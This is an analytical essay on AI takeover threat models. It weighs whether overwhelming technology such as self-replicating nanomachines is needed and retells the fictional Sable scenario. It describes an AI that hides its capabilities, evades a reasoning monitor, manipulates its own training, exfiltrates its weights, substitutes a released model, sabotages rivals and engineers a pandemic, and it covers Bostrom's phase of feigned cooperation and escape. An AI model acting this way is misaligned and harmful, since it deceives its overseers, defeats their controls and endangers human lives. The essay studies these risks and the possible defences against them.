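# Does an AI takeover require overwhelming technology, or only a winning position?

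## What counts as a takeover and as a winning position

An AI takeover is an event or longer process in which one or more AI systems take lasting control of humanity's future from the people who held it, against their wishes. Researchers disagree about what an AI would need to do this. Some of the best-known scenarios depend on technology far beyond our own, such as microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Others depend on persuasion, hacking, money, or a slow handover of work and decisions to machines.

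Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, write that a superintelligence could gain control of the future without "an utterly overwhelming technological advantage", though it would probably have one anyway. They make this claim in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Because they think a superintelligence doesn't need such an advantage, the AI in the book's Part II takeover story has no general ability to build things atom by atom.

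Yudkowsky and Soares say their account of the likely technology is a guess and that their argument does not depend on it. A critic who showed that atom-by-atom construction is impossible, or a century away, would therefore refute only that guess. But calculations of how powerful such machines could be do not support the claim that an AI could win without them. That claim needs separate evidence about what a very capable planner could do with more ordinary means.

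### Takeover and superintelligence

Most definitions of takeover agree on the central case but differ on which others count. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems that would prefer a world under their full control, and that may therefore choose to disempower humans completely. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a narrower definition in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, in which AIs that go badly against their developer's intentions seize effectively all power. He excludes cases where some other human group controls the AIs, as well as power that AIs get by trading with humans, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals.

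*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overturns the existing political or military authority. Such a coup would not be an AI takeover, even if the same technology determined the outcome, because people would still be in charge. Voluntary handover is harder to classify. If people pass more and more decisions to AI systems because the results are good, nobody loses anything against their will at first, but the process becomes a takeover when people want control back and cannot get it.

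A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. *Superintelligent*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must either beat all humans by a significant margin or perform as well as possible in every cognitive domain. (The second option covers games like noughts and crosses, where perfect play only draws against a competent opponent.) Both definitions concern only mental ability, so a new superintelligence might own no factories, weapons or money. Yudkowsky and Soares drop the assumption of overwhelming technology but keep that of overwhelming intelligence, and a sceptic can still doubt that intelligence turns into power.

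An AI might not need to be superintelligent to take over. Kaj Sotala, who researched AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, argues in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that it would need only the abilities a takeover requires. He calls these crucial capabilities and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. How much of each would be dangerous depends on the defences against it, so the same skill at making pathogens poses a smaller risk when the world's biological defences are better.

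### Killing people, disabling civilisation and gaining control

An AI could kill every human, or wreck the institutions and infrastructure that let humans resist, or gain lasting control. These outcomes differ in how hard they are to achieve, and people often use arguments about one as evidence about another.

Extinction has been studied in the most detail. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes how Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US policy research organisation RAND, worked with an engineer and a mathematician on how an AI could cause it. The team set aside outcomes such as the collapse of society. It judged that even launching all 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Two methods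 seemed possible to the team, though very hard. An AI could use a combination of engineered pathogens and find some way to reach the communities that isolated themselves, or it could release a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide.

Vermeer adds that the AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions, and be able to carry on without humans. The last requirement also matters for takeover. But organised resistance would probably end long before the last survivors died, so an AI that wanted only to remove its opposition could stop at a point that Vermeer's team would have counted as a failure. The difficulty of causing extinction is therefore weak evidence about how hard a takeover would be.

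Lasting control and human extinction can each happen without the other. The wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the dominant party may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. An AI that released a lethal pathogen but could not keep power stations running by itself would destroy humanity and then stop working. Another AI might gain control and kill hardly anyone. That could still be an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, quoted in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, because Ord's test is whether humanity loses its long-term potential.

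Greenblatt distinguishes taking control from killing people. He guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, human extinction would be about 25 per cent likely. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects around 35 per cent of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone now alive (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51). Most of the extinction risk in his estimate comes after the takeover, from industrial expansion by AIs that care too little about humans to work around them.

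Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so his figures deserve little weight. He thinks less powerful AIs would be more likely to kill a large share of humanity, because they would struggle to secure victory otherwise. If so, a takeover without overwhelming technology could kill more people than one with it. But he also thinks an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to spare people.

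John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He argues that humans would fight back, so they would die as a by-product of industry only if they had lost all their power almost at once. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, collected sets of events that an AI takeover might resemble. In this exercise, which he calls rough, he found that the expected degree of AI control over the world far exceeded the odds of extinction.

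### Decisive and major strategic advantages

The standard term for what a takeover requires is "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book, summarizes it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom distinguishes this from a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. An agent could have the advantage and choose not to create a singleton.

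Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how capable everyone else is. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. This is hard to judge even with hindsight. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recently recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

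Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage includes "other advantages", which can be money, allies, secrecy or a place inside systems that people cannot do without. This makes it nearly true by definition that a takeover needs a decisive strategic advantage. If an AI gained lasting control of the world, its advantages were evidently enough, unless it was lucky. The real dispute is over how much of the advantage has to be technology.

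Writing on national strategy often narrows the term to military strength. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the assumption that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also starts with military advantage, but then considers whether a state could gain a decisive advantage through super-persuasion, or by turning an economic lead from AI workers into stable control. Someone who uses only the military sense will conclude from the definition alone that an AI without superior weapons cannot take over.

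Sotala proposed a lower bar, a major strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He defines a catastrophe as serious damage on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. He argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) that it may be unwise to look only at AIs that could dominate the world. For example, an AI that destroyed a large part of humanity and perished in its own attack would have caused a catastrophe without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

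He gives two further reasons in the 2018 summary. An AI with rivals might act before its advantage was decisive, and a catastrophe that left most people alive could disrupt institutions so badly that they handled the next dangerous AI worse. This is a good argument about what people should guard against, but it doesn't show that takeover is any easier, because an AI with a major strategic advantage could kill ten million people and still lose.

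### Winning positions in chess and elsewhere

A winning position is a situation from which an AI could take control of the future despite the resistance it would probably meet, whatever the source of its strength. The phrase comes from games. It helps to distinguish position from resources because, in chess for example, a player with fewer pieces can still have a winning position.

In 1851, Adolf Anderssen beat Lionel Kieseritzky in London with far less material, the chess term for the pieces on the board. In what is now called the Immortal Game, Anderssen gave up a bishop, both rooks and, in the ending that books usually print, his queen. Kieseritzky lost only three pawns. Anderssen still delivered checkmate with his two knights and remaining bishop, while most of Kieseritzky's pieces stood where they could not defend their king.

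A player with extra material can also fail to win. A king and two knights cannot force checkmate against a lone king. If the defender also has a pawn, the knights can sometimes force checkmate, because the defender can still move the pawn and so cannot escape by stalemate.

Anderssen needed his opponent's mistakes to win, and modern players regard some moves on both sides as unsound. An AI would likewise have to beat only the defence it actually met, not the best one humanity could mount in theory. But a position that is won in theory can still be very hard to win in practice. Some endings with two knights against a pawn take more than a hundred moves of perfect play, and grandmasters have failed to win them. Chess players also see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas an AI planning a takeover would have to act on guesses about people, machines and institutions. This might make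 a long plan much less reliable than a long combination in chess.

### Is overwhelming technology necessary, sufficient or likely?

An overwhelming technological advantage means technology so far ahead that the other side has no effective defence, whatever its numbers or plans. A technological edge means better technology in some respects, but not enough to settle the contest alone. People often confuse three questions about an overwhelming advantage: whether an AI could take over without it, whether it would be enough for a takeover, and whether a superintelligence would probably have it. Such an advantage could be enough without being necessary, and we could know both of those things without knowing how likely a superintelligence is to have it.

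Technology that by definition allows no defence is not necessarily enough for a takeover, for two reasons. The AI must also stay in control after defeating everyone, which requires it to maintain itself. And the advantage must belong to a single agent or to a group that acts together. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, but if different parties controlled different copies, there might be no one with a strategic advantage.

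Yudkowsky and Soares think nanotechnology would close the first gap, because self-copying machines could build the AI's own infrastructure. They think a lead of only months might then be enough to destroy all competitors, which would close the second gap.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed a dissenting passage to Grace's post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone. A small group with better technology will still do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its lead outweighs its smaller size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

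| View | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | No | Yes, for the first to have it | Yes, probably |
| Sotala | No; a few crucial capabilities or a gradual shift of power could do | Yes, as one route among several | Left open |
| Christiano, in Grace | Close to yes, for a small group | Yes, if the jump is very fast, and more so if it is a surprise | No |
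| Vermeer, in Scientific American (extinction only) | No; pathogens or greenhouse gases might do | No; the AI also needs the aim, human help and the ability to go on alone | No estimate |

Christiano's answer on necessity assumes that the contest is one of total output. Diego Caleiro objected in the comments that a project would not have to outproduce the world if it could gain control of a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it could steal faster than the world economy grew. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought others were much more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to plunder the world without serious repercussions. He allowed that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but in 2014 he expected the world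 to have prepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

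## The case that superior technology would decide it

Christiano's point about how new technologies spread may not hold for machines that copy themselves from common materials in hours or days. If an AI built such machines first, its industry would double in days instead of decades, so it would not have to outproduce the world economy from existing factories.

### From weak abilities to fast infrastructure

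Yudkowsky (2008) made an early version of this argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. An AI that starts out as software can affect the physical world only in weak ways, such as sending messages, spending money and placing orders. Yudkowsky compared its task to that of a hacker who gains full control of a computer system by combining minor flaws, none of which is enough alone. If one path fails, the hacker tries another.

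Yudkowsky presumed that the AI would seek what he called rapid infrastructure, a means of acting on the outside world at large scale and high speed. In his example, the AI learns to predict how proteins fold, a problem scientists had not yet solved. It designs some proteins, orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories, and finds a person who will mix the products without knowing their purpose. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine that builds a better one, and so on. He imagined that this could take about a week. In that time, an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would do as much thinking as a person could in about 19,000 years.

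He did not offer this as a forecast, and he expected a smarter planner to find something better. This makes the argument hard to refute by attacking a single step, but also hard to confirm. People already order DNA and hire helpers, but nobody has made the crude machine on which the later steps depend. He also assumed enormous power out of caution. If an AI design would hurt people once the AI could do anything it liked, he considered the design faulty even if the AI never became that powerful.

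Bostrom gave a fuller sequence in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, another post in the reading group on the book, condenses it into four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. The AI overtakes them at AI design, and its abilities rise very quickly.
3. It prepares in secret. It makes a long-term plan, pretends to be cooperative and escapes from any confinement.
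4. It acts openly, perhaps starting with an attack that removes human opposition.

During the secret phase, Bostrom's AI might earn or steal money, spread to more computers, hack into automated laboratories or recruit helpers. He thought one compliant person would probably be enough, because that person could make the AI's first tools for it. The AI would stop hiding only when it no longer needed secrecy, so the first clear sign of conflict might come after people had lost the ability to win.

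Technology research is one of six "superpowers" that Bostrom lists, along with strategy, hacking, social manipulation, economic productivity and the ability to amplify its own intelligence. An AI has one of these only if it is substantially better at that task than the rest of civilisation combined. Bostrom can imagine a specialised engineering AI with only the technology superpower, though he suspects it would need wider skills to obtain materials and deal with faults.

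He thought an AI might also win without new weapons, by manipulating politics and financial markets or by hacking existing weapons. But he thought these methods might be needlessly slow compared with machinery that works at molecular speed. His case for advanced technology is therefore largely about speed, and it leaves open whether an AI could win more slowly without it.

### How atom-by-atom construction would work

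Atomically precise manufacturing means building objects by placing atoms or molecules exactly where a design requires. Many writers call it molecular nanotechnology. Nobody can yet do this for arbitrary objects, but every living cell does a restricted version of it.

The cell's factory is the ribosome, a molecular machine with more than 100,000 atoms. It reads a strand of genetic instructions three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies the amino acid it adds to a growing chain. Cells use about twenty kinds of amino acid, typically with ten to twenty-five atoms each, and a typical protein is a chain of hundreds. The chain folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Given different instructions, the same ribosome makes a different protein. Some proteins help form other materials, such as the mineral in bone and the lignin in wood.

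In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to algae as proof that a solar-powered factory a few thousandths of a millimetre across can copy itself in less than a day. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) treats biology as a lower bound on what an AI could build. It argues that even this level of technology would be enough to displace humans rapidly, since an AI could design organisms to replace human work. On that view, superior technology could decide a takeover even if the AI built nothing that outperforms living organisms.

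#### Why evolution leaves better designs unreached

If better molecular machines are possible, we might expect billions of years of evolution to have produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that natural selection is slow and can reach only some designs. A mutation that raises reproduction by 3 per cent, which is a large effect, takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. It has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading at all. These figures come from two standard approximations, 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations and a probability of 2*s*, where *N* is the population size and *s* is the advantage. (Their figure of 2,763 generations for a population of a million looks like a slip, as the same formula gives about 921.)

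Changes that help only in combination are much harder for evolution to reach. If five genes each occur in 10 per cent of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five, so selection rarely acts on the combination. In the giraffe, for example, a nerve between the brain and throat runs down the whole neck, loops around the main artery from the heart and climbs back up, a detour of about fifteen feet. The equivalent nerve in fish took a direct route to the gills. Rerouting the giraffe's nerve would need several simultaneous changes that are useless separately.

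A molecular arm for placing atoms would also be useless until it was complete. If this argument is right, the absence of such arms in nature is poor evidence that they cannot work.

#### Why protein is weak

Strong covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, link a protein's chain, but much weaker attractions hold the folded chain in shape. A bond between two carbon atoms has an energy of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that the attractions between folded parts of a protein are ten to perhaps thousands of times weaker. Diamond is strong because every carbon atom has four covalent bonds in a rigid, regular pattern.

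They think this weakness made proteins easier to evolve. A small mutation in a loosely held structure often produces a slightly different protein that still works, whereas a mutation in a tightly bonded one is less likely to produce anything useful. An engineer doesn't need materials that improve through random errors, and so could use stiffer ones.

#### What mechanosynthesis adds

In ordinary chemistry, people mix molecules and rely on random collisions to join them. Ribosomes control the order in which the pieces join, but the pieces are always amino acids. Mechanosynthesis is a proposed way to move reactive molecules or atoms into place mechanically so that they bond where intended. A machine repeating this step under instructions could build dense, strongly bonded structures in shapes that neither mixing nor protein folding can produce.

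Building the first such machine seems to require tools as precise as the machine itself. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting with ribosomes, which would make proteins that grip and move other molecules. The proteins would assemble small tools from stronger materials, and those tools would then make more precise ones. Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain that genes could produce tiny devices for manipulating individual atoms, but they only outline this path and give no designs for the intermediate tools.

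### What Drexler and Freitas calculated

The main technical work on such machines is *Nanosystems* (1992) by the engineer Eric Drexler. He chose designs he could analyse with confidence over those that might perform best. For example, he considered computers made of sliding diamond rods because they were easier to analyse than electronic ones. One gear of the kind he explored has about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

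Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, used Drexler's figures to ask how fast self-copying machines could spread. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) reports that Drexler designed a molecular arm of about 4 million atoms that would make a million placements a second. Drexler also calculated that a complete manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 17 minutes. Making each kilogram of product would give off about 100 megajoules of heat, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood.

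From this, Freitas estimated that the simplest self-copying machine would need two arms and a small computer, and would contain at least 70 million atoms in total. Two arms would take 35 seconds to place that many if every placement added one atom, but Freitas allowed about 100 seconds.

Later calculations and designs made some of these machines look better. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated 10,000 times less heat per computing operation than *Nanosystems* had, though with less cautious assumptions. Drexler had sketched an arm with millions of atoms, and a later design needed only 2,596. But these designs exist only on paper, and a working device could have problems that no one has thought to calculate.

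The artificial red blood cell designed by Freitas (2000) gives the clearest comparison with biology. It is a sphere one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across that would store oxygen at 1,000 times atmospheric pressure. He calculated that a vessel of diamond or sapphire-like material that size could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, a hundredfold safety margin. The device would deliver 236 times as much oxygen to the tissues per unit volume as natural red cells, and a person could go without breathing for about four hours. The design has 18 billion structural atoms and includes an onboard computer, chemical and pressure sensors, and pumps that run on glucose from the blood.

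No one has built this artificial red cell, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might fail. They use it to show how far natural red cells are from physical limits. In another page of the supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they say it is hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would invent, but easier to predict that it would get close to those limits.

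Calculations like these have sometimes held up well. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a barely visible speck of dust. A modern two-terabyte memory card holds about one fifty-seventh as much data in a somewhat larger piece of material. Storage has become denser, as Feynman expected, but engineers still fall short of his figure after more than sixty years, so knowing that a technology is physically possible isn't enough to predict when it will arrive.

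### How fast self-copying machines could multiply

Suppose a replicator has a mass of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg, about that of a cube one micrometre wide and twice as dense as water. Suppose also that it doubles every hour, the rate that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drexler's work. After *n* doublings, the total mass is *M* = *M*₀ × 2ⁿ, where *M*₀ is the mass of the first machine. All living things contain roughly 5.5 × 10¹⁴ kg of carbon. To match that mass, the replicators need

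*n* = log₂(5.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 98 doublings,

which takes just over four days. After one day they would weigh about 34 micrograms, after two days about half a kilogram, and after three days more than 9,000 tonnes. Most of the growth comes at the end, so the starting and final amounts matter surprisingly little. Freitas used a figure for living carbon twice as large, and this would add only one hour.

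The calculation leaves out energy. If building a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules, replicators that copy themselves every hour need about 28 kilowatts per kilogram. They would reach a million tonnes after about 79 hours and would then need about 28 terawatts, more than humanity uses today. They could burn living matter as fuel, but wood holds only about 19 megajoules per kilogram, so they would need another source, such as sunlight, to convert everything.

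The replicators would also have to get rid of heat. Freitas calculated that machines would need about 20 months to consume the whole biosphere without warming the Earth by more than about 4°C, which he considered close to the threshold for immediate detection. By his method, the replicators in the example would reach that limit after about 87 doublings, when their total mass was around 360 million tonnes. The rest of their growth would take about two months instead of eleven hours. If their controller did not care about detection, the machines could run hotter, but even at the boiling point of water, the last doubling in Freitas's calculation would take about twelve days.

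Raw materials are another limit. Drexler-style designs need far more sulphur than living things contain, which Freitas thought could make copying up to 41 times slower. Machines built from air and powered by sunlight would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Freitas considered this very difficult but possible in theory, while the computer scientist Hal Finney called it "pretty questionable" in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). If such machines worked, one with a radius of one micrometre would need between 3 and 15 hours to collect enough solar energy to copy itself. Smaller machines would be faster, until the swarm began to shade itself.

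The machines must also reach new material. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would take about a month to cover the Earth, although starting in many places would shorten this. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that real replicators would wear out, suffer damage or switch to other work, which simple doubling ignores.

#### The correction to Freitas

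Freitas presented his results as limits on how fast machines could consume the biosphere, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue in a footnote that these are not true limits. Freitas gave his airborne machines heavy radiation shields because Drexler had assumed that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. In Freitas's smallest long-lived design, the shield accounts for about 99 per cent of the mass. Drexler made his cautious assumption to show that the machines would work even under bad conditions. But in an estimate of how fast they could spread, it makes them look slower and safer than they might be.

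Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They suggest the true minimum time could be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years. Thirty days seems much easier to defend than three hours, because the correction removes the shielding but not the limits on heat and travel. To finish in three hours, the machines would have to waste about a hundredth as much energy as Drexler's typical figure to avoid boiling the planet's water, and cross half the globe from a single starting point at nearly two kilometres per second.

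#### Why the limits may not prevent a takeover

Most of these limits apply to consuming the whole biosphere, and a takeover would need much less. A million tonnes of machinery that could make computers, power plants and weapons to order might be plenty. If each doubling took a day instead of an hour, the power demand at any given size would fall to one twenty-fourth, and building the million tonnes would still take only 79 days.

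Some algae double more than once a day, but they have not covered the planet because they run short of light and nutrients and other organisms eat them. Artificial replicators would escape some of these limits only if someone designed them to, and an AI directing their growth could also move supplies to where they were needed. The 79-day figure assumes that the AI always does this well.

Human defence is the other possible check, and Freitas was fairly optimistic about it. He recommended that satellites watch for unexplained heat and that governments prepare defensive machines in advance. Defenders would have some advantage, since destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Freitas and Merkle thought effective countermeasures were feasible, though they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

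But Freitas assumed that the defenders would have comparably sophisticated molecular technology, which they would lack in the takeover case. Satellites might reveal a growing hot spot weeks before it became unmanageable, and people would have to respond with existing weapons. Bombing might work against a few sites, but would be much less promising against machines that had already spread widely, especially if the AI had prepared for it during the secret phase.

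### Turning a lead of months into permanent control

If two AIs start with the same machine and the same doubling time, the one that starts earlier will have 2^(*L*/*T*) times as much machinery as the other, where *L* is its lead and *T* is the doubling time. If the machinery doubles every day, a thirty-day lead gives it about a billion times as much. With a doubling time of twenty years, which would be fast for an economy, the same lead gives it about 0.3 per cent more.

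This advantage would not last by itself. The leader's growth slows when it runs short of sunlight, heat capacity or materials, and a rival could then catch up. To make its lead permanent, the AI has to stop others from building the same machines before they catch up, for example by seizing or destroying laboratories and computers. Yudkowsky and Soares think a lead of months might be enough because copying is fast. Yudkowsky had earlier called this kind of situation a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the first mind to cross some threshold.

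Faster research could widen the gap further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. If that century of progress took four years, a one-month lead would equal about two years of progress at the ordinary rate.

Overwhelming technology would also make an attack less destructive. Bostrom considers why the United States did not try to dominate the world while it alone had nuclear weapons. One reason he gives is that a war of conquest would have been almost unthinkably destructive even then. A country that could disarm everyone else at the press of a button, with no deaths and little damage, would be much more tempted. An AI with fast, precise machinery might be in a similar position, and it might not care about human deaths in any case.

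After a takeover, keeping control could be easier than gaining it. *Superintelligence 8* explains Bostrom's view that a patient, unified agent without opponents could eventually expand across much of the accessible universe, even if it started with only humanity's present abilities. It could avoid dangerous experiments, and self-copying machinery would keep it supplied.

The argument is weakest for the period before the first machine works, because the lead starts to compound only after that. An AI that needed two years of laboratory work to build the machine could lose a six-month lead before it finished.

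## The book's scenario without atomically precise manufacturing

Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that gains control of the world over about three years. For nearly all of that time, Sable has no machine that can build things atom by atom. It develops one only in Chapter 9, when people already depend on it for medical treatment and its robots have replaced many dead workers. Because the story is fiction, it is not evidence of how often such a plan would work, but it makes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about technology specific enough to check.

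### The overnight test at Galvanic

In the book's scenario, a fictional company called Galvanic has just trained an AI named Sable. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI in Context's companion to a video retelling, quotes the book's passages on what is new about Sable. It has a long-term memory more like a person's (page 117) and reasons mostly in vectors, which are lists of 16,384 numbers, instead of words (page 118). It also performs better the more machines it runs on at once, which Galvanic's scientists call a parallel scaling law (pages 117 to 119).

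Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and gives it a set of hard mathematical problems. At a hundred vectors per second on each chip, it produces

100 × 200,000 × 57,600 ≈ 1.15 trillion vectors.

If each vector counted as one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need more than 14,000 years to match Sable's output. Each of the 200,000 chips contributes only 5.76 million vectors, about thirty days of that person's thinking, so an organisation of 200,000 people could think as much in a month. Sable's advantage over such an organisation comes from the assumption that its parts share what they remember and learn, and so work as one mind.

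Galvanic has rewarded Sable in training for seeking knowledge and using resources efficiently. It has also trained Sable not to escape, with safeguards that worked on earlier models. During the night, Sable spends most of its capacity on learning and improving how it thinks. Its thoughts change so much that an alarm meant to catch dangerous reasoning fails to go off (pages 121 to 123). Sable then concludes that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions.

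Sable has no internet connection, so it uses the further training that Galvanic's engineers intend to give it. They will train it on the thinking that solved the problems, and Sable arranges that thinking so that future copies will share its plan (page 128). It solves a few of the problems. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but doesn't because a proof would attract too much attention. The engineers are pleased with the results, train on them, and release Sable to corporate customers days later.

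### Money, computing power and human helpers

Copies of Sable on the customers' networks begin to work together and get Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways this might happen, without relying on any one of them. Through some mixture of theft, fraud and diverted server time, Sable then obtains 2,000 GPUs, 1 per cent of the number in the overnight test. It uses them to run an unmonitored copy that directs the others.

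Sable does not make itself superintelligent at this point, because more training might change its aims and it doesn't understand its own workings well enough to redesign itself by hand. It has the same difficulty with its successors that Galvanic had with Sable. Instead, it replaces Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release, with a version of its own choosing (page 136). Once the public starts using Sable-mini, Sable can reach people all over the world.

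According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the copies spend two months earning money as remote freelancers, running scams, befriending lonely people, influencing lobbyists and looking for ways into biological laboratories. One human helper houses advanced robots in a remote barn. After another three months, rival AI developers become Sable's main concern. It spoils their training runs, creates scandals and turns researchers against their employers.

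In the story, Sable needs only a modest number of helpers, most of whom don't know what they are helping with. Some military laboratories remain out of reach because their networks have no outside connection, so a rival could still appear there. Sable also cannot simply destroy its opponents, because it still depends on people to run the power stations and make the chips.

### The pandemic and the world's dependence

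Sable has been building versions of itself that are smarter in one narrow field but damaged so that they follow orders. One specialises in biomedicine (page 144) and helps Sable design a contagious disease that seems mild at first and later causes cancer. Manipulated people and a run of accidents let the disease out of a laboratory.

Existing drugs are too few and do not treat every case. Sable-mini can design a treatment for an individual patient, so the world uses all its GPUs to run it. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died. That would be about 800 million people today, eighty times Sotala's threshold for a global catastrophe. AI researchers die in unusually large numbers because many of them attended a conference in the city where the outbreak began. The shortage of workers ends resistance to automation. A year later the cancers return, and factories begin to make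 humanoid robots to replace the dead.

Sable probably reaches a winning position during this period. Governments still have armies, and most people are still alive, but anyone who shut Sable down would also shut down the treatments. Secrecy protects Sable at least as much as this dependence does. Most people believe that Sable-mini is saving them, so they have no reason to resist, and those who might have recognised the danger are more likely to have died.

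### Where atom-by-atom construction enters

Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable finally understands its own workings. It can now improve itself without changing its aims, and it does so repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence. It turns to molecular engineering only after that.

In about a week of fast, parallel experiments, the AI develops what the book calls neo-ribosomes, tiny factories that do the work of a cell's ribosomes but can build with more strongly bonded materials. These lead to self-copying machines that use common elements from the air and may double every hour, much like the machines Drexler analysed. In their notes on the ending, Yudkowsky and Soares class both the neo-ribosomes and the later machines as molecular nanotechnology. The rest of Chapter 9 covers fusion reactors, boiling oceans and probes sent to other stars.

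The supplement's discussion of nanotechnology puts a superintelligence's likely thinking speed at 10,000 times a human's or more. At that speed, it would do about 190 years of thinking in a week, although experiments would still take real time. Even if a week is absurdly short, changing it to twenty years wouldn't save anyone in the story. Sable would still control the treatments, the computers and a growing number of robots during those years. It would only need to keep them running, which depends on whether robots could replace the remaining human workers.

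### Sable's advantages at each stage

| Stage | What Sable gains | Main source | What people could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | A hidden plan that later copies share | Planning | Stopped the run once they could not follow its reasoning, or refused to train on the results |
| Escape | A copy that nobody monitors | Planning and technology (hacking) | Guarded the weights better and watched for copies working together |
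| Early growth | Money, 2,000 GPUs and helpers | Influence, with some hacking | Checked who was using large amounts of computing power and who remote workers really were |
| Sable-mini | Contact with people everywhere | Technology (hacking) | Confirmed that the released model was the one they had trained |
| Sabotage | More time without a rival | Planning, influence and hacking | Shared and investigated unexplained failures |
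| Pandemic | Fewer opponents and a need that only Sable can meet | Technology (biology) | Screened DNA orders, secured laboratories and prepared treatments |
| Dependence | The world's GPUs, and robot factories | Influence, through its role in medicine | Kept essential services that could run without Sable |
| Chapter 9 | Superintelligence and molecular machines | Technology | Probably nothing by then |

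Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most such measures would help. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another page of the supplement, they consider checks on DNA orders and a major effort to secure the internet. A laboratory in a country without checks might sell suspicious DNA for a high enough price, and a clever AI might disguise what it was ordering. They argue that any AI able to secure the internet against a superintelligence would almost surely be dangerous itself. Even if people closed both routes, the AI could start a religion or buy robots and build its own laboratory. They conclude that the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it.

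This reply is more convincing for a superintelligence than for the AI in most of the story. Until Chapter 9, Sable cannot safely improve itself, runs its central copy on 2,000 GPUs and fears rivals it cannot reach. Closing one route might delay it by months, and an engineer who noticed that Sable-mini had been swapped could expose the whole plan. Ordinary precautions look most useful in the early rows of the table. They would matter less once the world relied on Sable for treatment, because taking them would then mean giving up something people needed.

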